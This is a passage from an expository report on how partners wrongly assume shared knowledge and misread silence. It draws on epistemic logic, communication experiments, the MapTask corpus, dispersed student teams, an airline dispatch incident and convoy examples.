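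A applies Bayes' theorem correctly but wrongly treats each silence as independent evidence that B is aware. An unaware B is silent every time for the same reason.

### Not knowing that one does not know

Formal models of knowledge often include a principle called *negative introspection*: if a person doesn't know something, he knows that he doesn't know it. In symbols, ¬K*p* → K¬K*p*, where K means "the person knows that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) also calls it the "axiom of wisdom", after Socrates, who knew that he did not know. Ben violates it when he doesn't know about the allergy and doesn't know that he doesn't know.

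Vanderschraaf and Sillari, in *Example of a Nonpartitional Knowledge function*, illustrate the failure with Arthur Conan Doyle's story about a dog in the night-time. Sherlock Holmes draws a police inspector's attention to what the dog did, the inspector objects that it did nothing, and Holmes replies that this was the curious incident. Vanderschraaf and Sillari replace the inspector with Holmes's friend Dr Watson and simplify the story to two possible worlds. In ω₁ an intruder broke in and the dog barked, and in ω₂ there was no intruder and the dog was quiet. Each man's *possibility set* contains the worlds he can't rule out, and he knows a claim if it is true in all of them.

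| Actual world | Holmes's possibility set | Watson's possibility set |
|---|---|---|
| ω₁ (intruder, barking) | {ω₁} | {ω₁} |
| ω₂ (no intruder, no barking) | {ω₂} | {ω₁, ω₂} |

Both men would notice barking, but only Holmes notices its absence. The principle fails for Watson in ω₂:

1. Watson would know that there was an intruder in ω₁, but he doesn't know it in ω₂.
2. So the claim "Watson does not know that there was an intruder" is true only in ω₂.
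3. To know that claim, he would have to rule out ω₁.
4. In ω₂ he can't rule out ω₁, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know.

If Watson had noticed that he knew of no intruder, he could have reasoned that he would have known if there had been one, so there must have been none.

Holmes's inference has the same form as A's. A dog that met an intruder would bark, this dog didn't, so there was no intruder. The inference works in the simplified version because a dog doesn't have to know that it is supposed to bark. A reasons like Holmes, but about a partner who may be in Watson's position. Conan Doyle's original plot is closer to the breakdown. Somebody did visit that night, but the dog kept quiet because it knew him, so a listener who took the silence to mean that nobody came would have been wrong.

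*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021; written in 1989) uses the same two-world structure for several ordinary errors, including failing to notice that something has not happened. In its example, a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays, and scientists who detected them would investigate and find the cause. If there were no rays, the scientists might never think to look for them, and so would remain unsure whether the ozone layer was decaying.

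Geanakoplos finds that this kind of error need not hurt the person who makes it. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, and a bet wins 1 in the world with the signal and loses 2 in the other. Someone who reasons like Watson bets when he notices the signal, declines when he is in doubt, and gains one half on average. With no information, he would always decline and gain nothing. In the breakdown, B's failure to notice does more damage because A also draws a conclusion from B's silence.

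Failed negative introspection doesn't cover everything this report means by unawareness. The shop assistant knows that she lacks the alarm code, but she doesn't know that anyone expects her to have it, which is ordinary ignorance of a different fact.

The two-world model also puts Watson in doubt, since he considers both worlds possible. Dave was not in doubt about whether Gary had an exercise ready, because the idea had not occurred to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists hoped that dropping negative introspection would be enough to represent unawareness, but Dekel and colleagues showed in 1998 that standard models are unsuitable for it. Heifetz and colleagues proposed a non-standard model in 2006. Geanakoplos's more general framework allows for worlds that a person can't imagine, which is closer to Dave's situation.

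### Whether a careful partner would discount silence

Even if A knows all this, he can give silence the right weight only if he also knows what share of the people who lack X are unaware that they should have it. Knowing how often people ask is not enough. In the worked example, 27% of those who lack the file ask at the first opportunity. If A knew this figure but treated each silence as a separate test, he would be 99.5% sure after ten silences that the other person has the file, when the correct probability is 92.8%.

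A's experience is also a poor guide. Suppose he hands over 1,000 such jobs, so that 100 people lack the file. About 30 of them know they need it, and practically all of these ask within three opportunities. The other 70 never ask, and A will assume they had the file unless something goes wrong and someone traces it back to the missing file. Otherwise, the only people he knows lacked the file are those who asked for it, so his record will appear to confirm the asking premise.

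Even a rough allowance would help. If A assumed that 10% of the people who lack the file don't know they lack it, his confidence could never rise above 98.9%, however long B stayed silent. He would put the risk at 1 in 91 or higher, instead of 1 in 9,000. He would still be too confident, but he might think the risk justified a phone call.

But A has to think to make the allowance for X, and he can't make it for everything he believes B knows. He would do best to reserve it for things B could lack without noticing, such as a second file when the first has arrived. To recognize these, he has to picture the job as it looks to someone who has never heard of X. He also needs some doubt to begin with. In the example he starts at 90%, but if he had watched Veronica attach a file and assumed it was complete, he might have started so close to certainty that he never considered what B's silence meant.

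## Experiments on how far people overestimate being understood

In the worked example, A was 90% sure that B had the file before B had a chance to ask for it. The more confident A is at the start, the less reassurance he needs from B's silence. Psychologists have measured this kind of confidence by having one person convey something to another, then comparing how well each thinks it went with how well it actually went. Their results mainly concern the first step of the breakdown, A's false belief that B knows X.

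### Speakers and overhearers

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud so that a listener would understand one particular meaning. Schonwlad described the procedure for the University of Chicago's news office in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*. In each of forty pairs, the speaker read out sixteen sentences. The grammar of twelve sentences allowed two readings, as in "Angela shot the man with the gun", where either person could have had the gun. The other four each contained a word with two senses, such as "letter" in a sentence about a typist trying to read one without her glasses. The experimenters warned the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous.

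Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) report in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* that 80% of the speakers overestimated how often listeners had understood them. Listeners misunderstood 39% of the sentences, and they were as confident when they misunderstood as when they understood.

It is harder to establish how large the overestimate was. Schonwlad writes that when speakers thought the listener had understood, they were wrong in 46% of cases, and that they wrongly thought they had failed in only 12%. These figures don't fit with the 39%. Listeners would have done worse on the sentences speakers felt sure of than on the ones they doubted, and speakers would have doubted at least a quarter of the sentences that listeners understood. The numbers do fit if 46% is the share of misunderstood sentences that speakers thought had got through, and 12% is the share of understood sentences that they thought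 had failed. Speakers then believed that listeners had understood this share of the sentences:

0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 ≈ 0.18 + 0.54 = 0.72

So speakers thought they had been understood about 72% of the time, but they had actually been understood 61% of the time. On this reading, a speaker who thinks he has been understood is wrong about a quarter of the time (0.18 / 0.72), which is much less alarming than nearly half.

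In a second experiment, other people who knew what the speaker meant listened to recordings of the pairs and said which meaning they thought the listener had understood. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate the speaker's success. This counts against the simplest explanation, the *curse of knowledge*, which is that people who know something struggle to imagine not knowing it. The overhearers also knew the intended meaning, so the act of speaking must have contributed to the speakers' overestimation.

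Keysar and Henly conclude that speakers exaggerate how much their own cues, such as pauses and emphasis, clarify their meaning. Keysar compared them to people who feel that choosing their own lottery numbers improves their chances. Speakers overestimated more when the grammar was ambiguous than when a single word was, which fits this account because intonation cannot distinguish the two senses of a word like "letter". Still, a 2003 study by Snedeker and Trueswell, which Abbaschian cites, found that speakers can use intonation and pauses to let a listener resolve an ambiguous sentence before it is finished.

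The overhearer result doesn't rule out a role for knowledge, because the overhearers were also calmer, judging from recordings with nothing to perform. In Newton's 1990 study, a better-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge, people who tapped out familiar tunes greatly overestimated how often listeners would recognise them. The tappers both knew the tune and performed it, so the study can't separate the effect of knowing from that of performing.

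If speaking itself inflates confidence, that explains Gary's mistake better than Ana's. Gary chose the word "presentation" with his own meaning in mind. A colleague who knew what he wanted and read his request might have noticed that it was vague. Ana never told Ben about the guest at table two, so she couldn't have overestimated how clear her words were. She overestimated what he could hear from where he stood, which these experiments don't measure.

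People also overestimate how well they are understood in writing. According to *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau and colleagues, 2022), Kruger and colleagues found in 2005 that the sender of a sarcastic e-mail "hears" the sarcasm as he writes, so it seems obvious to him. Recipients also overestimated how well they had understood. The curse of knowledge can't explain their error, because they didn't know what the sender meant. As Ren and colleagues describe the work, people expect to detect sarcasm equally well in any medium, although they do worse when they read a message than when they hear it.

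### When speaker and listener are both wrong

Lau and colleagues asked both speakers and listeners how well they had done. They recruited 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, most of them in Beijing, and seated each pair back to back so that they could communicate only by voice. The speaker had to say twelve phrases that a listener could take in four different ways. Someone who asks what you have been up to, for instance, might be making a friendly enquiry, complaining that you are late, hinting at infidelity or wondering whether you are planning a surprise. The experimenters chose one meaning at random for the speaker to convey, and the listener picked from the four. Both had an incentive to succeed.

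Listeners chose correctly 44% of the time, compared with the 25% they would have scored by guessing. They thought they had chosen correctly 85% of the time, an overestimate of 41 percentage points. Speakers thought the listeners were right 70% of the time, an overestimate of 26 points.

In 61% of cases, both the speaker and the listener believed the phrase had been understood, but in 48% of those cases it hadn't been. So for about 29% of all the phrases, the listener misunderstood and neither person realized it. This is close to the first two steps of the breakdown. The listeners resembled Veronica more than Dave, since they held a wrong interpretation and were satisfied with it. But unlike someone who has never heard of X, they knew there was a particular meaning to find.

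Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Across the twelve phrases, the correlation between a listener's confidence and his accuracy averaged only 0.17, and for speakers it averaged 0.23. A pair who checked only when one of them felt unsure would have caught few of their mistakes.

### Familiarity raises confidence more than understanding

People expect to communicate better with those they know. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2011) tested this with the phrases that Lau and colleagues later adapted. One study used sixty students who came as pairs of friends, and another used twenty-four married couples who had been together for 14.4 years on average. Two pairs at a time sat in a circle facing outwards. Each person in turn read ten phrases to the other three and then guessed how many each listener had understood.

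Speakers expected their friends to do much better than strangers, but the friends' advantage was too small to be statistically reliable. Speakers also expected their spouses to do better, but the spouses scored no better than strangers. On a scale from 0 to 10, speakers rated their confidence at 6.27 for their spouse and 5.00 for strangers, and listeners' ratings showed a similar difference. The study of couples compared only twelve sessions, so it could have missed a small real advantage, though one smaller than the speakers expected.

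Shared language has a similar effect. Lau and colleagues played recordings of the Mandarin speakers to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese and gave them the phrases and meanings in English. Ren and colleagues tested languages close to the listener's own. They played recordings of either Spanish or the Northern Jiangsu dialect of Chinese to 116 Italians and 296 Mandarin speakers, so each group's close language was the other's distant one. As a baseline, 259 native Spanish speakers listened to the Spanish recordings.

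| Study | Listeners | Language they heard | Right | Thought they were right | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Americans | Mandarin | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| Lau and colleagues | Mandarin speakers | Mandarin | 44% | 85% | 41 points |
| Ren and colleagues | Italians | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 26% | 54% | 28 points |
| Ren and colleagues | Italians | Spanish | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
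| Ren and colleagues | Spaniards | Spanish | 42% | 89% | 48 points |
| Ren and colleagues | Mandarin speakers | Spanish | 32% | 77% | 45 points |
| Ren and colleagues | Mandarin speakers | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 30% | 83% | 53 points |

Ren and colleagues showed every listener a translation of each sentence before playing it, so familiarity with the language could help only with the way the speaker said the words. Italians who heard Spanish were right 14 points more often than those who heard Chinese, but they thought they were right 26 points more often. Mandarin speakers were no more accurate with the closer language, but they trusted their answers more.

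Lau and colleagues and Ren and colleagues may have inflated the overestimates by asking for a yes or no after each phrase. Someone who thinks each of his answers has a 60% chance of being right should say yes all twelve times, and the researchers would then record that he expected a perfect score. The Italians who thought they were right about 80% of the Spanish phrases rated their confidence at 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, not much above the midpoint. Savitsky and colleagues avoided this problem by asking speakers for a total, and their speakers still overestimated, so the yes-or-no question probably explains only part of the gap.

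Ren and colleagues also use the confidence ratings to explain the effect. When they controlled for confidence, the difference between close and distant languages was no longer significant. But a confidence rating and a yes-or-no judgement about the same answer measure nearly the same thing, so the analysis mostly shows that people who feel surer are more likely to say they are right. It doesn't explain why a familiar language makes them feel surer.

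Savitsky and colleagues suggest that people keep track of a stranger's perspective because they know it may differ from their own, but are less careful with a friend's. They cite earlier studies in which friends' sense of how much they had in common grew faster than what they actually had in common. They also accept that closeness can help, since friends may feel freer to ask when they are confused, and a chef and a sous-chef may communicate very well about cooking. Problems arise when people who know each other well are just as confident about a subject where their knowledge doesn't overlap.

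This suggests that long-standing colleagues are most at risk of the breakdown when a job takes them slightly outside their routine. Gary and Veronica worked together, and he described what he wanted in one word. But none of these experiments tested working teams on their own tasks, where years of practice should improve understanding as well as confidence.

### Listeners who allow for a partner's view

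People aren't always this self-centred. In another experiment, Savitsky and colleagues seated a "director" and an "addressee" on opposite sides of a grid of sixteen slots. The addressee could see into all of them, but five were hidden from the director. The director told the addressee which objects to move. By "the mouse", he meant a computer mouse that both could see, but on some trials there was also a toy mouse in one of the hidden slots. To choose correctly, the addressee had to remember that the director didn't know about the toy.

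A camera tracked the eyes of 96 addressees, some paired with a friend and some with a stranger. Most looked at the toy at least once (65% with a stranger and 63% with a friend), but they usually corrected themselves before reaching for it. They moved the wrong object on 15% of trials with a stranger and 24% with a friend.

Savitsky and colleagues conclude that people start from their own view and then make an effort to correct it, and that they make less effort with friends. This means A can allow for what B doesn't know. But the addressees in the experiment knew exactly where their view differed from the director's, because the experimenter had told them which objects the director couldn't see and they had practised from the director's side. In the breakdown, A has no idea that his view differs from B's, so he has no reason to correct for the difference.

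### When partners can ask

One objection to these experiments is that the listener couldn't ask "what do you mean?" Bob Ladd, commenting on Language Log's *Illusions of understanding*, pointed out that Lau and colleagues' listeners could rely only on tone of voice and similar cues. Another commenter, Jonathan Smith, suggested that people might judge their success more accurately face to face.

Lau and colleagues say their results apply directly to one-way messages such as e-mails, voicemails and lectures, but only tentatively to conversation, where people can discover a misunderstanding and repair it. They also suggest that the experiments may understate how much people overestimate being understood. Their participants knew that every phrase was ambiguous, a warning people don't get in ordinary conversation. And research on how people repair misunderstandings in conversation rarely checks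 whether they ended up understanding each other.

Lau and colleagues also cite a field study by Chang and colleagues (2010) of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. The researchers asked the departing intern what the most important information about each patient was, and asked the incoming intern what he thought it was. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern did not name the departing intern's item, yet both rated the handover highly. These were real conversations between people who could ask questions. But the incoming intern may have heard the item and judged something else more important, so the study doesn't show that he lacked the information. Ren and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as a loss of about 60% of the information.

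Feedback can also mislead. Lau and colleagues describe Y. Bassok booking a ticket with a travel agent. When the agent asked for his first initial and surname, he said "Y", and she explained that she needed it for the reservation. He realised she had heard "why", told her that Y was his initial, and spelled his surname, B-A-S-S-O-K. She said OK and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass. She had heard the last two letters as the word "OK", and he had taken her own "OK" as proof that she had the name.

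The ban on questions matters more for the four steps than the contrived phrases do. Because listeners weren't allowed to ask anything, the experiments couldn't include the third step, in which the listener fails to ask, or the fourth, in which the speaker misreads that silence.

### Maps that differ

The best evidence from free conversation comes from the HCRC MapTask corpus, 128 recorded conversations that Anderson and colleagues published in 1991. Two people each have a map that the other cannot see. The "giver" describes the route on his map so that the "follower" can draw it on hers, and both can ask anything they like. About half of the 267 landmarks differ between the maps. Some are missing from one map, some have different names, and some appear twice on the giver's map but only once on the follower's.

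Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, used the language model GPT-5 to read the transcripts. For each of 13,077 references to a landmark, it recorded which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener thought the speaker meant. The two matched in 72% of cases. In 26%, the listener had not settled on a landmark, often having said they couldn't find it. In 1.82% (239 cases), the speaker and listener had different landmarks in mind but thought they agreed. This rate was 7.07% before the researchers excluded cases in which the pair used different names for the same landmark.

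So when people can talk freely, they rarely misunderstand each other without noticing. These unnoticed misunderstandings were far more common when a landmark appeared twice on the giver's map and once on the follower's (12.0%) than when it was the same on both (0.2%). *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), which reuses these annotations, likewise attributes most of the misalignment to doubled and missing landmarks. Followers readily say when they don't have a landmark, but a follower who sees only one vast meadow has no reason to ask which of two the giver means.

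In one conversation the giver mentioned a meadow, meaning the lower of two. The follower asked, "a vast meadow?" and the giver confirmed it. The answer was true, but the description fitted both meadows, and the follower settled on the upper one, the only vast meadow on his own map. When he described it as just below the blacksmiths and carpenters, the giver accepted this, and for a while they were talking about the same place. Later the giver returned to the lower meadow, and the follower couldn't find it.

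Speakers in the corpus also treat their own experience as shared. Li and colleagues cite Bard and colleagues (2000), who found that speakers pronounce a landmark's name less clearly the second time they say it, even if the listener didn't hear it the first time.

The low rate of misunderstanding should be treated with caution. Li and colleagues checked GPT-5's labels against a human's for 504 references and found at least one error in 5.6% of them. That is three times the rate of misunderstanding they were measuring, although not every error would change the count. GPT-5 also saw both maps at once, and the researchers think this led it to miss misunderstandings that look like noise when both maps are visible. In one conversation the giver mistook the finish for the start, and the pair understood the route differently for nearly half of the conversation, but the model didn't detect this. Abbaschian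 calls the findings only suggestive because they rely on a language model. The rate is also per reference, and the 239 misunderstandings in 128 conversations average nearly two per conversation.

The map task allows the first three steps to occur. The giver believes the follower has the right landmark, the follower has the wrong one without knowing it, and so she doesn't ask. The transcripts can't establish the fourth, because a giver who carries on after "mmhmm" may have taken it as proof that she understood or may never have wondered whether she did. To test that step, a researcher would have to ask the giver how sure he was that she understood, before and after she passed up a chance to ask.

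## Events that open the gap and inferences that widen it

In the map task, the researchers drew the differences into the maps before anyone spoke, but partners at work often start with the same information and their understanding diverges later. Klein and colleagues think this is inevitable, because people lose common ground in some respects while building it in others. Two colleagues who talk all morning have more and more conversation in common, but each also sees things the other doesn't and interprets them in their own way. Procedures and documents can't prevent this entirely.

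### Six reasons for losing common ground

Klein and colleagues take six reasons for these losses from the 2000 study of distributed replanning. They don't give a case for each, but Cramton's study of student teams, *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration* (2001), includes several. Cramton analysed the records of thirteen teams, each with two students in Virginia, two in Texas and two in Canada, Portugal or Australia. The teams had seven weeks to plan an internet business and worked together mainly by e-mail. Cramton had 1,649 of their messages, so she could often check who had received what.

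1. *The members have little experience of working together.* A Virginia student wanted a change to her team's home page. She told one of the Texas students by telephone, assuming that he would tell the other, and mentioned it to the second only in a postscript to a long e-mail. The second student later insisted that he had never heard of the request. Someone who had worked with the pair might have known how much they told each other.
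2. *They have different data.* Two Portuguese students were the first in their team to write, but they got two of the four addresses wrong. Five days passed before one of the Virginia students found the message, and by then the Americans were complaining that Portugal was silent.
3. *They don't know the reasons for a leader's instructions.* Requests between equals can fail in the same way. Two Texas students kept asking for online chats, and the Virginia pair refused because they thought a telephone call would be more efficient. Using chat counted towards the Texans' marks, but the Virginians never learned this and thought it was only a preference.
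4. *They don't see one another's workload and priorities.* Some students wrote nothing to their new team-mates for up to three weeks. Often they explained later that they had been taking examinations or finishing another project, which they had not thought to mention.
5. *They lose contact unexpectedly, or lack the skill to restore it.* The American members of one team thought that Portugal was six hours ahead of them, when it was five. The confusion lasted for two weeks and four online chats, with the Portuguese arriving on time and finding nobody there.
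6. *They don't check that messages have got through, and become confused over who knows what.* A Virginia student believed she had e-mailed her partners to say that she would be away for three days. Cramton couldn't find the message. With a deadline approaching, the exasperated Texans asked the Canadians whether it was true that the Virginia pair were on holiday.

Missing data, lost contact or an unexplained instruction can leave B without X. For the breakdown to occur, A must also be wrong about whether B has X, which is the confusion over who knows what. The list doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

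### The flight from Dallas to Miami

Several of these reasons combined on a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. Klein and colleagues take the case from a 1998 paper by Philip Smith, David Woods and others. Smith, McCoy and Orasanu (2001) give a fuller account in *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System* and describe the case as an actual incident.

The airline's dispatcher, on the ground, had to warn the captain of dangerous weather on the route. As the Boeing 727 crossed the Florida panhandle, a line of thunderstorms stretched from the Tampa Bay area south-east towards Miami. The dispatcher briefed the captain and recommended flying east to Ormond Beach, then south along the Atlantic coast to reach Miami ahead of the storms. The captain agreed, got approval for the change from the air traffic controllers at Jacksonville Center, and turned east.

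Controllers hand aircraft on to one another as the aircraft cross between sectors of airspace. At the next hand-off, the receiving controller rejected the new route because it was already congested with flights from Europe and the East Coast, and told the captain to return to the original one. The controller had no access to data showing the weather in southern Florida. The captain accepted the instruction, turned back to the south-west and flew down the other side of Florida. Traffic forced him to fly at 180 knots, which used extra fuel.

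When the captain was about to turn east for Miami, the storms crossed the airport and closed it. The aircraft began to circle, and controllers kept postponing the time it could expect to continue. The captain told the dispatcher only then that a controller had refused their route. The dispatcher had about thirty other flights to look after, thought he had dealt with this one, and hadn't noticed the change.

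The aircraft was now south of the storms and short of fuel. Every alternate airport except Key West either had thunderstorms or lay beyond them, and the aircraft was not authorised to use Key West. It reached Miami through severe turbulence. Klein and colleagues write that the crew decided to fly through the storms, while Smith and colleagues write that the aircraft broke through as the weather passed south of Miami.

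| | What he knew when the controller refused the route | What he assumed | What he lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | The storms, the reason for the new route, and its approval | The flight was on the new route and needed no more attention | News of the refusal |
| Captain | The storms, the reason for the new route, and the refusal | The controller had full information about the weather | The fact that the controller did not |
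| Receiving controller | The traffic on the east coast and the original route | The original route was still suitable, judging by his instruction | The storms and the reason for the new route |

After the refusal, the captain could have exposed the gap by saying, "We're on this route to avoid the thunderstorms near Miami." The controller would have learned that the original route led to a hazard, and his reply would probably have shown the captain that he hadn't known this. The exchange wouldn't have made room on the east coast, but they could have looked for another solution while the aircraft still had fuel and other airports within reach.

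The captain's silence is understandable. Cramton describes earlier research on how people judge what strangers know from the kind of person they are, for example by assuming that a taxi driver knows the way to the airport. A captain could reasonably expect an air traffic controller to know about a line of thunderstorms, and the controller had no reason to ask about storms he hadn't heard of. This matches the first three steps of the breakdown. The accounts don't show whether the captain took the lack of a question as confirmation or never thought about it.

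The captain could also have told the dispatcher straight away that he was back on the old route. The dispatcher could then have explained the purpose of the change or looked for another way round. If the captain thought the dispatcher had seen the refusal, there was a second breakdown, in which the dispatcher's silence would have looked like consent. If he didn't think to call, it was an ordinary omission. Neither account establishes which happened.

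Smith and colleagues trace the incident to how the system divides the work. Nobody could manage all the information, so each person handles a limited amount and has to judge when to involve someone else. This is why the controller's screen did not show the storms. The arrangement is usually efficient, but it fails when people make false assumptions about what a colleague has already considered, or misjudge whether a change of route is significant enough to mention.

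### How one false belief produces others

On the Miami flight, the captain's belief about the controller stayed the same while its consequences got worse. Klein and colleagues describe how a false belief can also lead to more false beliefs. A wrongly assumes that B knows X, then interprets what B says and does based on that assumption.

Suppose A assumes that B knows X, and B then does something odd for a person who knows X. If A doesn't realise he has made this assumption, he is unlikely to consider that B may not know X. He is usually much less certain of B's mood, motives or competence, so he changes his mind about those instead. He may decide that B is being careless or has some private reason. He then has two false beliefs, and he will use both to interpret B's next action. According to Klein and colleagues, A explains away each failed prediction with "more and more elaborate accounts",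 which take him further from the truth.

A flight simulation shows how two people can interpret one word differently. Researchers studying commercial pilots simulated a leak from the fuel tank in one wing. The crew thought a leak was unlikely and suspected a faulty gauge. The captain realised that a real leak would make one wing lighter and affect the handling, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no, which seemed to confirm that the gauge was faulty. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

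The aircraft had been handling badly. The first officer was so busy keeping it level that he had lost track of the discussion, and he assumed that the other two knew about the leak. He thought the captain was asking whether he could cope, and he could, so he said "No". The captain took this to mean that the aircraft was handling normally. The first officer was wrong about what the captain knew, and the captain wrongly assumed that the first officer understood why he was asking. At the debriefing, the captain and the flight engineer watched a recording and seemed to blame the first officer for his "No", until he asked to see it again and explained what he had meant.

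Cramton describes a longer series of misreadings between two students, Paul and Don. Paul's mailing list left out Don and included someone from another team, who never told Paul about the mistake. Don's messages reached Paul, so Paul had no reason to suspect that his own weren't reaching Don.

| What happened | Paul's picture | Don's likely picture |
|---|---|---|
| Paul sends six messages to his list, and Don responds to none of them | Don has read everything I have sent | Paul is contributing nothing |
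| Paul spends hours comparing chat rooms and proposes one, and within hours Don proposes another | Don has ignored my work because he resents my taking the initiative | The team needs a chat room, so I have suggested one |
| Paul writes to Don to check his address, and Don doesn't reply | I gave him the benefit of the doubt, and he has been rude again | Paul has finally written, and only to ask whether he has my address right |
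| Paul corrects the list and offers to send Don the earlier messages | The address was wrong, but he still ignored my work on purpose | Cramton does not report it |

Each event fits both Paul's view and Don's. Proposing a second chat room is rude if Don has read Paul's suggestion and helpful if he hasn't. Cramton had Paul's own account from a paper he wrote after the project, but she worked out Don's view from the messages that had reached him.

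Don's proposal is an example of a *coordination surprise*, an event that makes no sense given what someone believes about a partner. Klein and colleagues say such a surprise may lead people to look deeper and find the original mistake. Dave's workload had this effect on Gary in the Viennese Waltz. But they also say the usual first reaction is "Is he stupid, or crazy?", and that too often people discover the gap only after an accident or other failure. The Miami captain learned his route was a problem when he was already circling south of the storms.

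Don's proposal astonished Paul, who checked the address and eventually corrected the list. He no longer believed that Don had received his messages, but he still described the episode as a power struggle. Cramton found other cases in which impressions based on missing information outlasted the correction. She thinks this happens because people can't easily trace all the ways a mistaken fact has shaped their feelings about someone. Klein and colleagues' account ends when the gap is discovered, but the beliefs Paul had based on the original mistake lasted beyond that point.

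The account of how the gap grows rests on case analysis. Klein and colleagues don't measure how quickly partners' views of the situation diverge, or how often people explain away a surprise instead of questioning their assumption. Their examples show only parts of the process. Gary's surprise soon led him to the missing file, the captain in the simulator misread one answer, and the Miami flight shows a single false belief becoming more dangerous. Paul's case shows a longer chain, but Cramton looked for episodes of conflict, frustration or confusion, so partners who noticed a mismatch and easily cleared it up would be less likely to appear.

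### What silence meant

Cramton also judged whether certain problems were absent, present or serious in each team. Difficulty in interpreting silence was the only one that affected all thirteen teams, and it was serious in six. These figures reflect one researcher's judgements, but Cramton compared her impressions with those of a research assistant and with the students' papers, and went back to the e-mails when they differed.

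At various times, silence had meant that a student:

- agreed, strongly disagreed or didn't care;
- was away, busy or having technical trouble;
- didn't know how to raise a sensitive subject;
- hadn't noticed a question, or hadn't realised that anyone wanted an answer.

Students often took silence for consent when it came from disagreement or inattention. After one electronic vote, the Americans thought their Portuguese partners' silence meant agreement. When the Americans eventually asked, the Portuguese replied that the others "had decided everything" and that they themselves knew nothing about the chosen idea. In another team, a student about to go on holiday asked whether she needed to submit anything for the home page. Nobody answered, so she assumed everything was in order. After she left, her team-mates sent terse requests for the address of her personal page.

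Students also made the opposite mistake and took a technical problem or a wrong address for a refusal to take part. They misread a silence, which is closer to the last step of the breakdown than the actions misread by Paul and the captain in the simulator. The match is still partial, because Cramton's students were mostly waiting for replies to messages they had sent. In the breakdown, A may not have sent B anything, and A doesn't notice B's silence because A isn't expecting to hear from him.

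### Blaming the partner or the circumstances

When something went wrong, Cramton's students often blamed their partners' character. A member of the team that had miscalculated the time difference saw that others missed online chats and did not answer e-mails, and concluded that they were unwilling to work. Another student described distant partners as "belligerent, lackadaisical, and indifferent". Hostile groups formed in seven of the thirteen teams, and some students refused to send work to partners at another university.

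Drawing on earlier psychological research, Cramton suggests that people explain behaviour by character when they know little about the circumstances, and do so more when they have a lot to think about. Students working with strangers on other continents had both problems. In the breakdown, A has a further difficulty, because B's not knowing X would explain his behaviour, but A already believes that he knows it.

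Some students did look to circumstances for an explanation. In one team, four members voted for a business idea that the two Virginia students had never received, and the Virginians' proposal came back undelivered. Both were irritated, but one wrote that a team relying on e-mail should expect some confusion at first. The team did not split into hostile groups.

Cramton proposes that people blame a partner's character more readily when the partner is far away. The students' papers and e-mails show that they blamed one another, but she didn't count how often they blamed character and how often circumstances, and she had no face-to-face teams for comparison.

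She cites experiments by the communication theorist Rolv Blakar and his colleagues that test people's reactions more directly. The researchers gave pairs of family members city maps that differed, without telling them, and asked one person to describe a route to the other. The differences made the task impossible. Some people criticised their own explanations or their partner's, and others began to question the maps. Blakar and his colleagues suggested that blaming the situation tends to resolve such conflicts better, because it leads people to change how they communicate.

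## Partners who withdraw without saying so

Cramton's students sometimes thought that a partner had withdrawn when he hadn't. People also make the opposite mistake and keep relying on a partner who has stopped. Klein and colleagues call it a *defection* from the Basic Compact when one party has left the joint activity and the others still believe that the agreement holds. They treat defection as a particularly troublesome form of the breakdown.

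The paper accepts that "defection", or leaving a joint activity, is often reasonable, but leaving without a signal causes trouble. Its example of a proper exit is a driver rushing somebody to hospital, who turns on his hazard lights to warn others that he will be less predictable than usual and is not keeping to some of the rules. Most partners have no signal this clear. Because they never said aloud that they were working together, they rely on subtler signals to show that they have finished, and the other person can easily miss these.

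In a defection, the missing knowledge is that the partner has stopped. Suppose that Alice is leading Bob home in the two-car convoy. At a junction near his house she waves, meaning that he can find his own way from there, and heads for her own destination. It is dark, and Bob doesn't see the wave. The four steps are then:

1. Alice believes that Bob knows she has stopped leading him.
2. Bob doesn't know this, and doesn't know that there was a signal he should have seen.
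3. He therefore doesn't ask, for example by flashing his headlights or phoning her.
4. Alice takes the absence of a question as confirmation that he understood.

Alice, who has left, is Party A, and Bob, who is still following, is Party B. Bob also falsely believes that Alice is still leading him. Each one's silence supports the other's mistake.

### How a convoy falls apart

In an example from Klein and colleagues, a go-between arranges the convoy by mentioning to Alice that Bob will be following her, but Bob isn't sure that she agreed. When she leads him down a lot of side streets, he may infer that she doesn't know the way and leave the convoy. Alice then worries about where she lost him and circles back. Or Bob makes a brief wrong turn, and Alice concludes that he now knows his way and drives off, leaving him lost.

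In both versions, neither driver has withdrawn at the start. One driver wrongly infers that the other no longer needs the convoy, or can't lead it, and then withdraws without saying so. Mistakenly believing that a partner has withdrawn can therefore lead someone to withdraw.

Even the direct agreement that Klein and colleagues recommend can fail in the same way. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates this with a convoy that has no go-between. Both drivers intend to travel together until the follower knows his way home, and both know that each will do his part as long as the other does. Then the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives. He gives up the goal as impossible, and nothing in the agreement stops him from speeding away without telling the follower. Likewise, a follower who recognises his own neighbourhood can pull over to enjoy the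 scenery.

Two considerate drivers can run into trouble just because either could change his mind without saying so, even if neither does. The follower may see the leader make a turn and think the leader can no longer lead. Or the follower may stop because his car is failing, and the leader may think the follower knows the way. A follower who foresees this misunderstanding may be afraid to pull over, even though the leader would stop for him.

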